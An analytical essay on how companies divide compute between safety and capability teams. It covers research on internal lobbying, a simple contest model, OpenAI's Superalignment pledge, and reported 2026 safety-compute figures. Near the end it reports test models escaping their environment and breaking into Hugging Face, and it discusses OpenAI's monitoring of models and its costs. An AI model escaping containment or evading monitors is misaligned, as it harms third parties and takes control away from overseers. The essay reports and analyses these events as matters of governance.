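Firms don't record how many hours their managers spend lobbying, so researchers have to look for the effects of lobbying. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses the internal accounts of a European conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and 20 main business units. It compares what head office planned for each unit to invest from 2002 to 2006 with what the unit actually invested.

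Planning took most of the year. Unit managers put their proposals on standard forms, negotiated them with the head of their division and then with the executive board, and received a budget in October or November. They asked for more than they used, and their units invested less than planned 83 per cent of the time. A manager with an approved budget still needed separate permission for each large investment. These decisions were quicker and less formal, and the board considered the manager's reputation as well as the expected return.

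In six of the quarters, head office received a windfall, averaging €938 million, from selling shares it held in other companies. The units had not planned for this money, so the researchers could see which managers gained when head office suddenly had spare cash.

They measured each manager's power with six overlapping indices. One combined years at the firm, years in senior posts and time spent in the same unit as someone who later joined the executive board. Another recorded whether the manager shared the chief executive's native language, country of residence, university and academic subject. They based the rest on a survey of the managers, with questions such as whether the managers regularly stopped by headquarters to say hello or had lunch with their division head.

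In a quarter with a typical windfall, the average unit's investment rose by about 41 per cent. Managers at the 25th percentile of the career index raised investment by 2 per cent, while those at the 75th percentile raised it by 39 per cent. The gaps on the other indices were similar or larger.

Better management does not seem to explain the gap. Sales did not grow detectably faster in the powerful managers' units, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for elite degrees and outside directorships. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), reports that the more powerful managers overinvested and that their units later had lower performance and productivity.

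This evidence comes from one firm under one chief executive. Only 20 of the 43 managers answered the 2008 survey, and those who had left the firm were much less likely to reply. The career index is more convincing because it came from public records of managers' careers.

Power had no detectable effect on the planned budgets. Glaser and colleagues think the structured planning process probably neutralised it, and they recommend that firms also make rules for unexpected cash. An AI company can similarly gain unexpected computing capacity when a data centre opens early or a large customer leaves. If executives divided these extra chips informally, a safety team with a secure place in the annual plan could still end up with a smaller share of the total. Press reports describe OpenAI's leaders refusing a safety team's requests for extra chips, but a refusal alone doesn't show that lobbying was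 the cause.

The conglomerate had plenty of cash, whereas AI companies are short of chips. Glaser and colleagues cite an argument from the budgeting literature that politics matters most when a firm divides spare resources, and that scarcity leads it to rely more on technical and economic criteria. Scarcity might therefore make personal connections less useful, but it would not necessarily help a safety team, which does badly on most economic criteria.

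Windfalls and power also had no detectable effect on the units' research spending. Much of that spending pays scientists, who are hard to hire at short notice, and firms often set research budgets as a fixed fraction of sales. This is only partly reassuring for safety research, because a company can reassign chips much faster than it can hire or dismiss scientists. It could keep its safety researchers on full pay and report a steady research budget while losing them the compute they need for experiments to other teams' lobbying.

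Personal ties can also carry useful information. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that, in large American firms, division managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital. These ties were associated with worse investment where governance was weak, but with better investment where head office otherwise knew little about the division, perhaps because the chief executive could trust what a friend told her. Jandik and Salikhova similarly found that investment followed growth prospects more closely in well-connected firms. A safety lead whom the chief executive trusts may get more chips for good reasons, but the team's share then depends on one relationship.

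### How finance chiefs defend the budget

In the 2010 survey by Hoang and colleagues, 56 per cent of finance chiefs agreed that division managers try to influence how head office allocates capital. About half said divisions' forecasts were too optimistic, and only about a third considered them relatively reliable. Head office doesn't have a neutral formula to use instead, and the executives in Graham, Harvey and Puri's survey relied partly on gut feel.

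Hoang and colleagues also asked what firms do to get honest forecasts. The most popular answer, which 73 per cent of finance chiefs rated very or highly important, was to tie division managers' pay to the whole firm's results. Sixty-nine per cent gave the same rating to demanding information that head office can check, and 53 per cent to requiring a return above the firm's true cost of capital.

A third gave it to guaranteed minimum budgets for each division, so these are an ordinary management tool, though a less popular one. A manager who is sure of some money has less reason to exaggerate the case for more.

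The more popular defences against lobbying would mostly hurt a safety team. If its manager's pay depends on company profits, she has less reason to report a danger that would delay a product. A higher required return rules out projects that earn nothing. About a quarter of the firms limited a division's investment to the cash it generated, which would leave a safety team with no chips.

Everyone who answered the survey works at head office, so it records only what finance chiefs think of their divisions. Division managers might have found more fault with head office. Only about 12 per cent of the firms that Hoang and colleagues approached returned complete answers.

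### Results that are hard to document

A firm that counters lobbying by demanding checkable information favours some units over others. In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002), Jeremy Stein distinguished hard information, which anyone can verify, from soft information, which only the person who gathered it can vouch for. A borrower's accounts are hard information, and a loan officer's impression of the borrower's honesty is soft.

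If a loan officer decides who gets the money, she can act on her impression of a borrower. If she has to persuade a manager two levels up, her impression counts for much less, because the manager can't tell whether it is sound and will tend to favour whoever has better documents. Once loan officers realise this, they stop forming careful impressions and put their effort into paperwork. Stein concluded that layered hierarchies do well when information is hard, meaning that others can verify it, and badly when it is soft.

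Safety teams can report some findings as numbers that others can check, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tests. But an experienced researcher may suspect that the model cheats less because it has learned to recognise the tests. That suspicion could matter more than the number, and it is much harder to convey to senior managers. Capability researchers also rely on hunches, but a good hunch soon produces a better benchmark score.

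Lobbying is also harder when more layers of management separate the safety team from whoever sets its budget. A safety lead who reports directly to a chief executive with a research background can explain her suspicion to someone able to judge it. At Google or Meta, a request may have to pass through the laboratory's leaders and then the parent company's. Distrust makes it harder to win approval. In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, head offices with serious conflicts of interest in their divisions relied more on their own strategic information and set lower limits on what divisions could spend without approval.

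### Two teams and a pool of chips

A small model shows what happens to a team whose arguments carry less weight. Suppose a safety team and a capability team compete for a discretionary pool of *B* chip-hours. Safety puts effort *x* into lobbying and capability puts in *y*, with both efforts valued in chip-hours. Safety's lobbying counts *w* times as much as its rival's, so it wins the pool with probability

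*wx* / (*wx* + *y*).

Safety chooses *x* to maximise its expected winnings minus its effort, *Bwx*/(*wx* + *y*) − *x*. It keeps adding effort until one more chip-hour's worth brings in exactly one more expected chip-hour, and capability does the same. The two conditions are

*Bwy* / (*wx* + *y*)² = 1 and *Bwx* / (*wx* + *y*)² = 1.

Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*, so the teams spend the same amount on lobbying, *Bw*/(1 + *w*)² each. The safety team wins with probability *w*/(1 + *w*).

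If the pool is 100,000 chip-hours and *w* is 1/4, each team puts in effort worth 16,000 chip-hours, and safety has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Safety's expected winnings are 20,000 chip-hours, so lobbying uses up four fifths of them. If safety loses an important ally and *w* falls to 1/9, each team puts in 9,000 and safety's chance drops to 10 per cent. The company wastes less effort because the contest is more one-sided. When there is little open conflict over compute, the reason may therefore be only that the safety team has almost no chance of winning.

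Now suppose head office ring-fences 20,000 chip-hours for safety, and either leaves the other 80,000 open to lobbying or assigns them permanently to capability.

| Arrangement | Safety's expected chip-hours, *w* = 1/4 | Safety's expected chip-hours, *w* = 1/9 | Both teams' lobbying, *w* = 1/4 | Both teams' lobbying, *w* = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool open to lobbying | 20,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 18,000 |
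| 20,000 ring-fenced, the rest open | 36,000 | 28,000 | 25,600 | 14,400 |
| 20,000 for safety, 80,000 for capability | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

Losing the ally halves safety's expected compute when the whole pool is open, but cuts it by about 22 per cent when a fifth of the pool is ring-fenced for safety. Leaving the rest open lets head office send safety extra chips in an emergency, but the teams still compete for it, so lobbying falls by only a fifth. The ring-fence may also help less than the table suggests. If executives decide that safety already has its share and stop listening to its other requests, safety will get only the ring-fenced compute.

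A complete split ends the lobbying and can suit both teams. When *w* is 1/4, the capability team expects to win 80,000 chip-hours and uses 16,000 on the contest, which leaves it with 64,000. It would therefore prefer any fixed split that gave safety less than 36 per cent. When *w* falls to 1/9, it expects to win 90,000 and uses 9,000, so it would accept a fixed split only if safety's share were below 19 per cent. The capability team would then want to overturn a 20 per cent safety share that both teams had welcomed at first.

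The model treats all lobbying as waste, although head office would learn something true and useful from some of it. It also assumes that nobody can change the ring-fence once it is set. If the chief executive can, the teams will lobby over the protected chips as well, and the first row of the table applies again.

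## OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, 2023 to 2024

After OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, its leaders still set the safety team's allocation every quarter, although the promise had looked to outsiders like a reserved budget. They dissolved the team after ten months. Most of what outsiders know about this period comes from anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI disputes their account of what it promised, and when senators asked about the pledge, it gave no figure for the compute it had delivered.

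### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment*. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. At the time, companies mostly did this by asking people to rate a model's answers and training it to give the kind of answers they preferred. OpenAI expected this method to fail for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, because the raters would no longer understand what they were rating. OpenAI gave itself four years to find a better method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

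The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the strategy as turning compute into alignment. The team had only about 20 people but would need a great many chips if the automated researcher worked.

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in the same announcement. The opening introduced the new Superalignment team and said OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute it had secured "to this effort". Further down, OpenAI described the amount as "20% of the compute we've secured to date" and said it would spend this on superintelligence alignment over four years. It called the team its main bet in basic research but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". Someone who read only the opening would assume that the compute was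 for the Superalignment team, but the later wording lets OpenAI give it to any team working on the problem.

Both versions base the amount on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that summer for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that this meant the chips OpenAI could already use plus those it had ordered. He also said the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". When Filan asked whether alignment would get the same proportion of new chips, Leike said it depended on how things went. He was fairly confident that the team could get more compute if it had a good plan for using it.

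These limits were easy to miss. Wiblin told listeners at the start of his interview that OpenAI would give the project over 20 per cent of its computational resources, without mentioning a cut-off date. Later he mentioned that some people had noticed the cut-off, and he passed on a sceptical listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities by much more.

Leike told Filan that 20 per cent was large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. If the figure had been much larger, he said, people could have doubted that the company would meet it and still train leading models. He also pointed out to Wiblin that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment. But the pledge made a good recruiting pitch, and the announcement ended with an appeal to machine-learning researchers, including those who had never worked on alignment. OpenAI could start using the pledge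 to hire long before it had to provide most of the chips.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that OpenAI never gave it the promised compute (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. All the sources agreed that the team never received close to a fifth of even the compute OpenAI had in July 2023.

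Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

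Executives handled these requests outside the regular budget, much as head office divided unexpected cash at the European conglomerate that Glaser and colleagues studied. At the conglomerate, connections affected how that cash was divided but had no detectable effect on the annual plan. Superalignment did badly in both the quarterly budget and the flex requests, so weak lobbying for spare chips can't fully explain its results.

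One source said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. The team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Without an agreed schedule, the team could not show that a given quarter's budget was too small.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas, according to the same source. Leike had told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale, so a small budget may have been reasonable for the first few months. The refused requests are harder to justify that way, because the team presumably had experiments in mind when it asked for more chips.

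### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and OpenAI rehired Altman. Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources said he never returned to work and had no further role in directing the team.

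Five of the sources said the team's trouble in getting compute grew worse after the crisis. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political influence to argue successfully for its allocation. One source disagreed, saying the shortages had existed from the start. Both accounts could be partly right if the shortage began in July and worsened in November. But if the dissenting source is right, Sutskever could not secure the team's compute even as a co-founder and board member.

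In mid-May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

Kahn's sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs or their company shares. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, gave a similar account under his own name. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), which he presented to a Senate subcommittee that September, he said the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He did not say how much the team had received.

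In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to a summary by Tech Brew, they reported that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the chips, not adjusted for their quality, the team's share of compute was even lower.

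The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Both men had come to distrust Altman. Amodei left OpenAI before it made the pledge, so his notes can't be the source of the figure.

### OpenAI's defence

On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

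Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was upholding its commitment. He described it as "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", for AI safety over a period of several years. He added that OpenAI had always intended it for safety efforts across the company and not for one team. Altman made the same point on X the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced. The description of the pledge changed along the way:

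| Who described it | A fifth of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| The senators' letter, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Several years |
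| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon had a point about the team, since OpenAI had written in the announcement that many teams would contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin the same within weeks. But Kwon and Altman also widened the pledge's purpose. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and had described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. If every kind of safety work counts, OpenAI can include work it was already doing when it made the pledge, perhaps even the safeguards on models in use. The senators had made this easier by asking about AI safety in general.

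OpenAI also had reasons for spreading safety researchers across the company. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to control future ones. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find its faults early and get them fixed.

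Leike himself had told Filan that working closely with other teams let his researchers find out whether their methods were useful. The practical side of alignment had already moved out of his old team and become a project of probably more than a hundred people. That arrangement suits problems in current models, but Superalignment worked on problems that had not yet appeared, and a team preparing the next release has little reason to put those first.

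### How much compute the pledge required

The missing schedule mattered because OpenAI's computing capacity was growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Each date falls roughly in the middle of one of the pledge's first three years. If the fleet grows about fourfold again, it will reach 7 million by the middle of the fourth year.

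OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it had secured by July 2023. If it was the 103,000 H100-equivalents in use at the end of that year, some of which would still have been on order in July, a fifth would be 20,600. According to Epoch AI, one-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. At those prices, renting 20,600 for a year would have cost roughly $360 million to $540 million.

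The table shows the share of the whole fleet that safety would get under two readings of the pledge. In one, OpenAI provides the full 20,600 every year. In the other, it spreads the 20 per cent over the four years and provides 5,150 a year.

| Year of the pledge | Fleet halfway through the year | Share if safety gets 20,600 every year | Share if safety gets 5,150 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
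| 2024–25 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025–26 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2026–27 | 7,000,000 (assumed) | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| All four years | | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Slower growth would not change the totals much. If the fleet had only tripled each year, they would be 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The amount on order matters more. If OpenAI had already ordered everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,000 H100-equivalents, and providing that many every year would take 3.3 per cent of the four-year total. Many people understood the pledge to mean a fifth of whatever OpenAI had in each year. That would take about 90 times as much compute as the reading in the table that requires the least.

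The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1 to 2 per cent is less than either reading requires for the first year, which covers almost all of the time the team existed. But if the team had continued and kept just 1 per cent of the fleet for all four years, it would have received slightly more compute than the 20,600-a-year reading requires. Nearly all of it would have come in the last two years.

OpenAI could also meet the least demanding reading of the pledge by providing nothing until the fourth year, then supplying all at once the compute that 20,600 H100-equivalents would deliver in a year. A fleet of 7 million could deliver that in about 26 hours. There is a reasonable case for saving much of the compute until late, because Leike expected to need the most once he had an automated researcher to run. But the team had to build that researcher first, and needed chips for the experiments. OpenAI had also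 set out to solve the whole problem within the four years, so chips that arrived at the end would have come too late for most of the work.

### Testing the theories

Of the three theories, only the bargaining theory predicts that a safety team's compute will shrink when the team loses a powerful ally. Five of Kahn's sources described such a decline.

The dissenting source's account fits winner-picking better, because under winner-picking a team with nothing to sell would get little compute from the beginning, whoever led it. The history of training on human ratings also fits winner-picking better. Leike told Filan that the method had made models much more valuable commercially, which made companies keener to invest in research of that kind. At OpenAI, ChatGPT's success turned the method into a large project. Under winner-picking, a safety method that helps to sell models would be expected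 to grow like this, although Leike was counting staff, not chips. The work had moved to other teams, so its success did not increase Superalignment's budget.

Corporate socialism, in which leaders even out allocations between teams, fits the record worst. Leaders with that aim would be unlikely to keep refusing requests from Superalignment, the team with the weakest commercial case. But Superalignment earned no revenue, so by commercial standards even 1 per cent of OpenAI's compute was a subsidy.

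The crisis changed the team's bargaining power, and it may also have made OpenAI's leaders lose trust in the team or its purpose, since Sutskever had just helped to remove Sam Altman, who then came back to run the company. OpenAI's other uses for chips were growing at the same time, which could have left less compute for safety research even if Sutskever had stayed. Kahn's sources supplied no quarterly record of requests and allocations that could separate these causes.

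One case also can't show how often compute pledges fail, because former employees have more reason to talk to reporters about a broken promise than about one that a company keeps. The pledge may even have done some good. Leike told Wiblin that it promised much more than a threefold increase in OpenAI's investment in alignment. If the promised increase was tenfold, alignment had been getting about 2 per cent before, and the *New Yorker*'s figure would mean that the team gained nothing. If it was fortyfold, alignment had been getting 0.5 per cent, and the same figure would mean that the team ended up with two to four times as much as before.

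### Who could have enforced it

The team's researchers had the most direct interest in the pledge, but it was a public announcement, not a contract to supply them with chips. Complaining in public was also risky. When Kahn wrote his article, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. In his letter to the senators, Kwon promised that OpenAI would no longer enforce such agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

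Several researchers resigned. Their departures damaged OpenAI's reputation but also made the pledge easier to ignore, because those who left were the ones who had been asking for the chips.

OpenAI's board had more power because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned, and Sutskever and several other directors lost their seats. Altman's allies have since filled the board, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation. Directors who had seen their predecessors lose their seats were unlikely to confront Altman over a quarterly chip budget.

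The senators could ask questions and publicize the answers, but Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to devote a given share of their compute to safety. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to pass broader AI safety laws, welcomed the senators' letter and pointed out that the public was relying mainly on voluntary commitments, "which have not always been honored".

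An employee who revealed that a safety team was getting fewer chips than its company had promised would probably have had little whistleblower protection. Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter that he had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too weak because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

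Even someone with the power to enforce the pledge would have had trouble proving a breach in 2024, because the four-year period runs until July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can say that the rest of the compute is still to come.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company merged safety with research under a new vice president, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described his replacement as an executive in charge of both safety and research teams.

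This may make it easier for safety researchers to explain their findings to the person who controls their budget. But that person also has to deliver better models, and the safety teams no longer have a head whose only job is to argue for them.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026) described the reported move as part of a restructuring in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a team can keep its name while losing its staff or chips.

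When the *New Yorker*'s reporters asked to speak to people at OpenAI who worked on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a similar disaster), a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the reporters that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Compute for those projects would count towards the pledge as worded in July 2023 only if they helped to align superintelligence, but nearly all of it might count under Altman's wording of August 2024.

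## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending in 2026

OpenAI assured senators in 2024 that it was keeping its compute pledge but gave no figure. In August 2026 it announced that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of some of its computing. In September Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute. The two percentages are not comparable because they are shares of different totals and cover different work. Anthropic's figure covers research but not safeguards, and OpenAI's covers only one safeguard.

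### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. The company also proposed measuring how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company wants to track compute because its allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort. Anthropic also calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

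The 6 per cent figure covers the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic calls it a conservative estimate, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic did not count projects that made models both safer and more capable as safety research. It also left out the compute for its safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model.

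The rule for mixed projects could make a large difference. Work like the early research on training with human ratings would presumably not count as safety work today. If, to use invented numbers, a company spent 6 per cent of its research compute on pure safety work and another 10 per cent on mixed projects, a looser rule would allow it to report 16 per cent without changing how it used its compute.

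If a company turned this measurement into a guaranteed minimum, the strict rule would keep commercially useful projects from counting towards it. But safety researchers might then avoid methods that also make models more useful, which are the methods companies most want to adopt.

Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of its compute for AI research and development, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Downing estimates that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, which implies that research took about two thirds. Six per cent of two thirds is 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute, or roughly $30 million for the week at the company's average rate of spending in the third quarter.

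Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 4 per cent of that is at least 40,000. This is about twice what OpenAI would have to set aside each year if its 2023 pledge meant a fifth of the chips it was running at the end of 2023.

News reports disagree about what another figure from the same week, 12 per cent, measures. According to IT之家, it was safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. That would be twice safety's share of all research compute, and the difference would matter more as AI does more of the research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead treats the 12 per cent as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would make it unrelated to safety.

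Anthropic's 6 per cent safety share is a measured figure that the company has not promised to maintain. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work only as an example of how compute figures might be used to manage the pace of development. The share could therefore fall to 3 per cent next year without the company breaking a pledge.

### What one week can show

Safety's share of research compute in a given week depends on what else the company is running. Suppose safety experiments use 6 of every 100 research chip-hours in a week when one large training run uses 40. If the run ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers until the next run begins, safety's share will rise from 6 to 10 per cent, even though the safety team has no more compute than before. Outsiders would need figures for many weeks, and the dates of the large runs, to see whether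 Anthropic's leaders had changed their priorities.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not capture the company's whole effort on safety. This is plausible, since a researcher can test many ideas on a small model. But the compute a team uses also depends on how much it is given. If a fifth of Anthropic's researchers worked on safety and used 6 per cent of the research compute, each would have about a quarter as much as a capability researcher. They might need no more than that, or they might be waiting for chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which by publishing how many safety staff it has and how much compute they requested but did not receive.

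Anthropic made this estimate itself. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, but it kept the right to redact an outside group's report on its research that autumn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

Critics have paid more attention to the other 94 per cent. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine actions that he thought fit poorly with Anthropic's stated concern about safety. The list included heavy use of compute to speed up AI research and $500 billion of deals for more compute, but not the 6 per cent. In his reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) published in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He also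 argued that Anthropic can do far more to raise the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier.

If Amodei is right, some of the compute Anthropic uses for capability research also serves safety, by keeping the company influential. But his argument doesn't show how much compute this requires, so Anthropic could defend almost any cut to safety research as a way of staying at the frontier.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

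OpenAI published its figure after a serious failure in July 2026, when models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. Its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes the cost.

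OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". For every 100 chip-hours a monitored model runs, OpenAI uses about another 20 to monitor it, so monitoring takes about a sixth of the total. The overhead varies a good deal between workloads, probably in part because suspicious activity triggers checks that use more compute.

Much of this inference happens during research. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and each attempt requires running the model. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools, whatever the purpose.

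OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute these rules cover. The table shows what share of that total, monitoring included, would go to monitoring if the overhead is exactly 20 per cent.

| Monitored inference, as a share of OpenAI's other compute | Monitoring, as a share of all OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use less than a fifth of its compute. Research and development made up only about half of its compute spending in 2025, and part of that half goes on updating models rather than on inference. Monitoring research alone therefore probably costs well under 9 per cent of the total. That cost could rise if OpenAI keeps the rule for Astra once customers are using the model, because it would then grow with sales. According to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety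 monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026), OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring.

Some readers soon misread the 20 per cent as a share of a larger total, as people had with the 2023 pledge. The academic Ethan Mollick described it as 20 per cent of "research inference compute". Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions, reported the figure correctly but later wrote that OpenAI was devoting 20 per cent of inference costs to monitoring. He also thought the rules covered most of the work that mattered. If so, Mollick's version may be close.

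The 20 per cent does not include the cost of stopping work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement, as were many workloads involving Astra. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

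If a tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had been doing the paused training, two weeks would come to about 58 million chip-hours, or about $117 million at $2 an hour. But OpenAI could use the chips for other things during the pause, and it did run smaller training jobs and tests. What it lost was probably mostly time against its rivals. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones. According to Constantin, Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down.

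### Cutting a budget and breaking a rule

A company's leaders can take chips from a safety research team without interrupting service to customers or delaying the next model, and any harm from the missing research may not appear for years. Monitoring is harder for OpenAI to cut because its rules require any team running Astra with tools to run the monitoring too. To save that compute, someone has to break the rule, change it, or give up running Astra with tools.

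The compute used for a required safeguard also grows with the company. If the monitored work grows fourfold, the monitoring needs about four times as much compute, unless it becomes more efficient. Nobody has to lobby for that increase, whereas a research team whose leaders set its budget every quarter has to win it each time.

But OpenAI writes the rule itself, and it was already revising its safety framework in August. It could later raise the level of capability at which monitoring begins, or exempt some kinds of work. It could also switch to a monitor that uses less compute but misses more. Outsiders who saw the overhead fall from 20 to 5 per cent would not know whether the monitoring had become more efficient or worse.

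Anthropic can also change its own rules. In its safety policy, it separates its plans for itself from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations. Calvin also complained that the latest version had dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risks were under control. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

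A safeguard can also lapse without anyone deciding to cut it. Anthropic discovered that its filters against bioweapons had been off on an internal platform, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff who read a small number of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it did not know about, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Such a lapse is harder to notice than a cut to researchers' chips, because it doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

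Monitoring also serves the company's interests more directly than long-term research does. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that OpenAI had paused as "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". Models that break into other companies' systems expose OpenAI to lawsuits, and models that sabotage their tasks are hard to sell. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI more credit, but he also argued that AI companies, including Anthropic, had invested so little in alignment and oversight that it was hurting their profits.

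If he is right, part of the underfunding is a mistake even by the companies' own standards. OpenAI's response in August is good evidence that it will spend heavily on safety when its own business is in danger, but much weaker evidence that it will do the same for research that mostly benefits outsiders.

### Does monitoring crowd out research?

The compute used for monitoring doesn't have to come from safety research. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said OpenAI had moved a lot of compute to both alignment research and the new monitoring. If so, both gained compute that had been going to other work. Altman gave no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much compute alignment research gained, or for how long.

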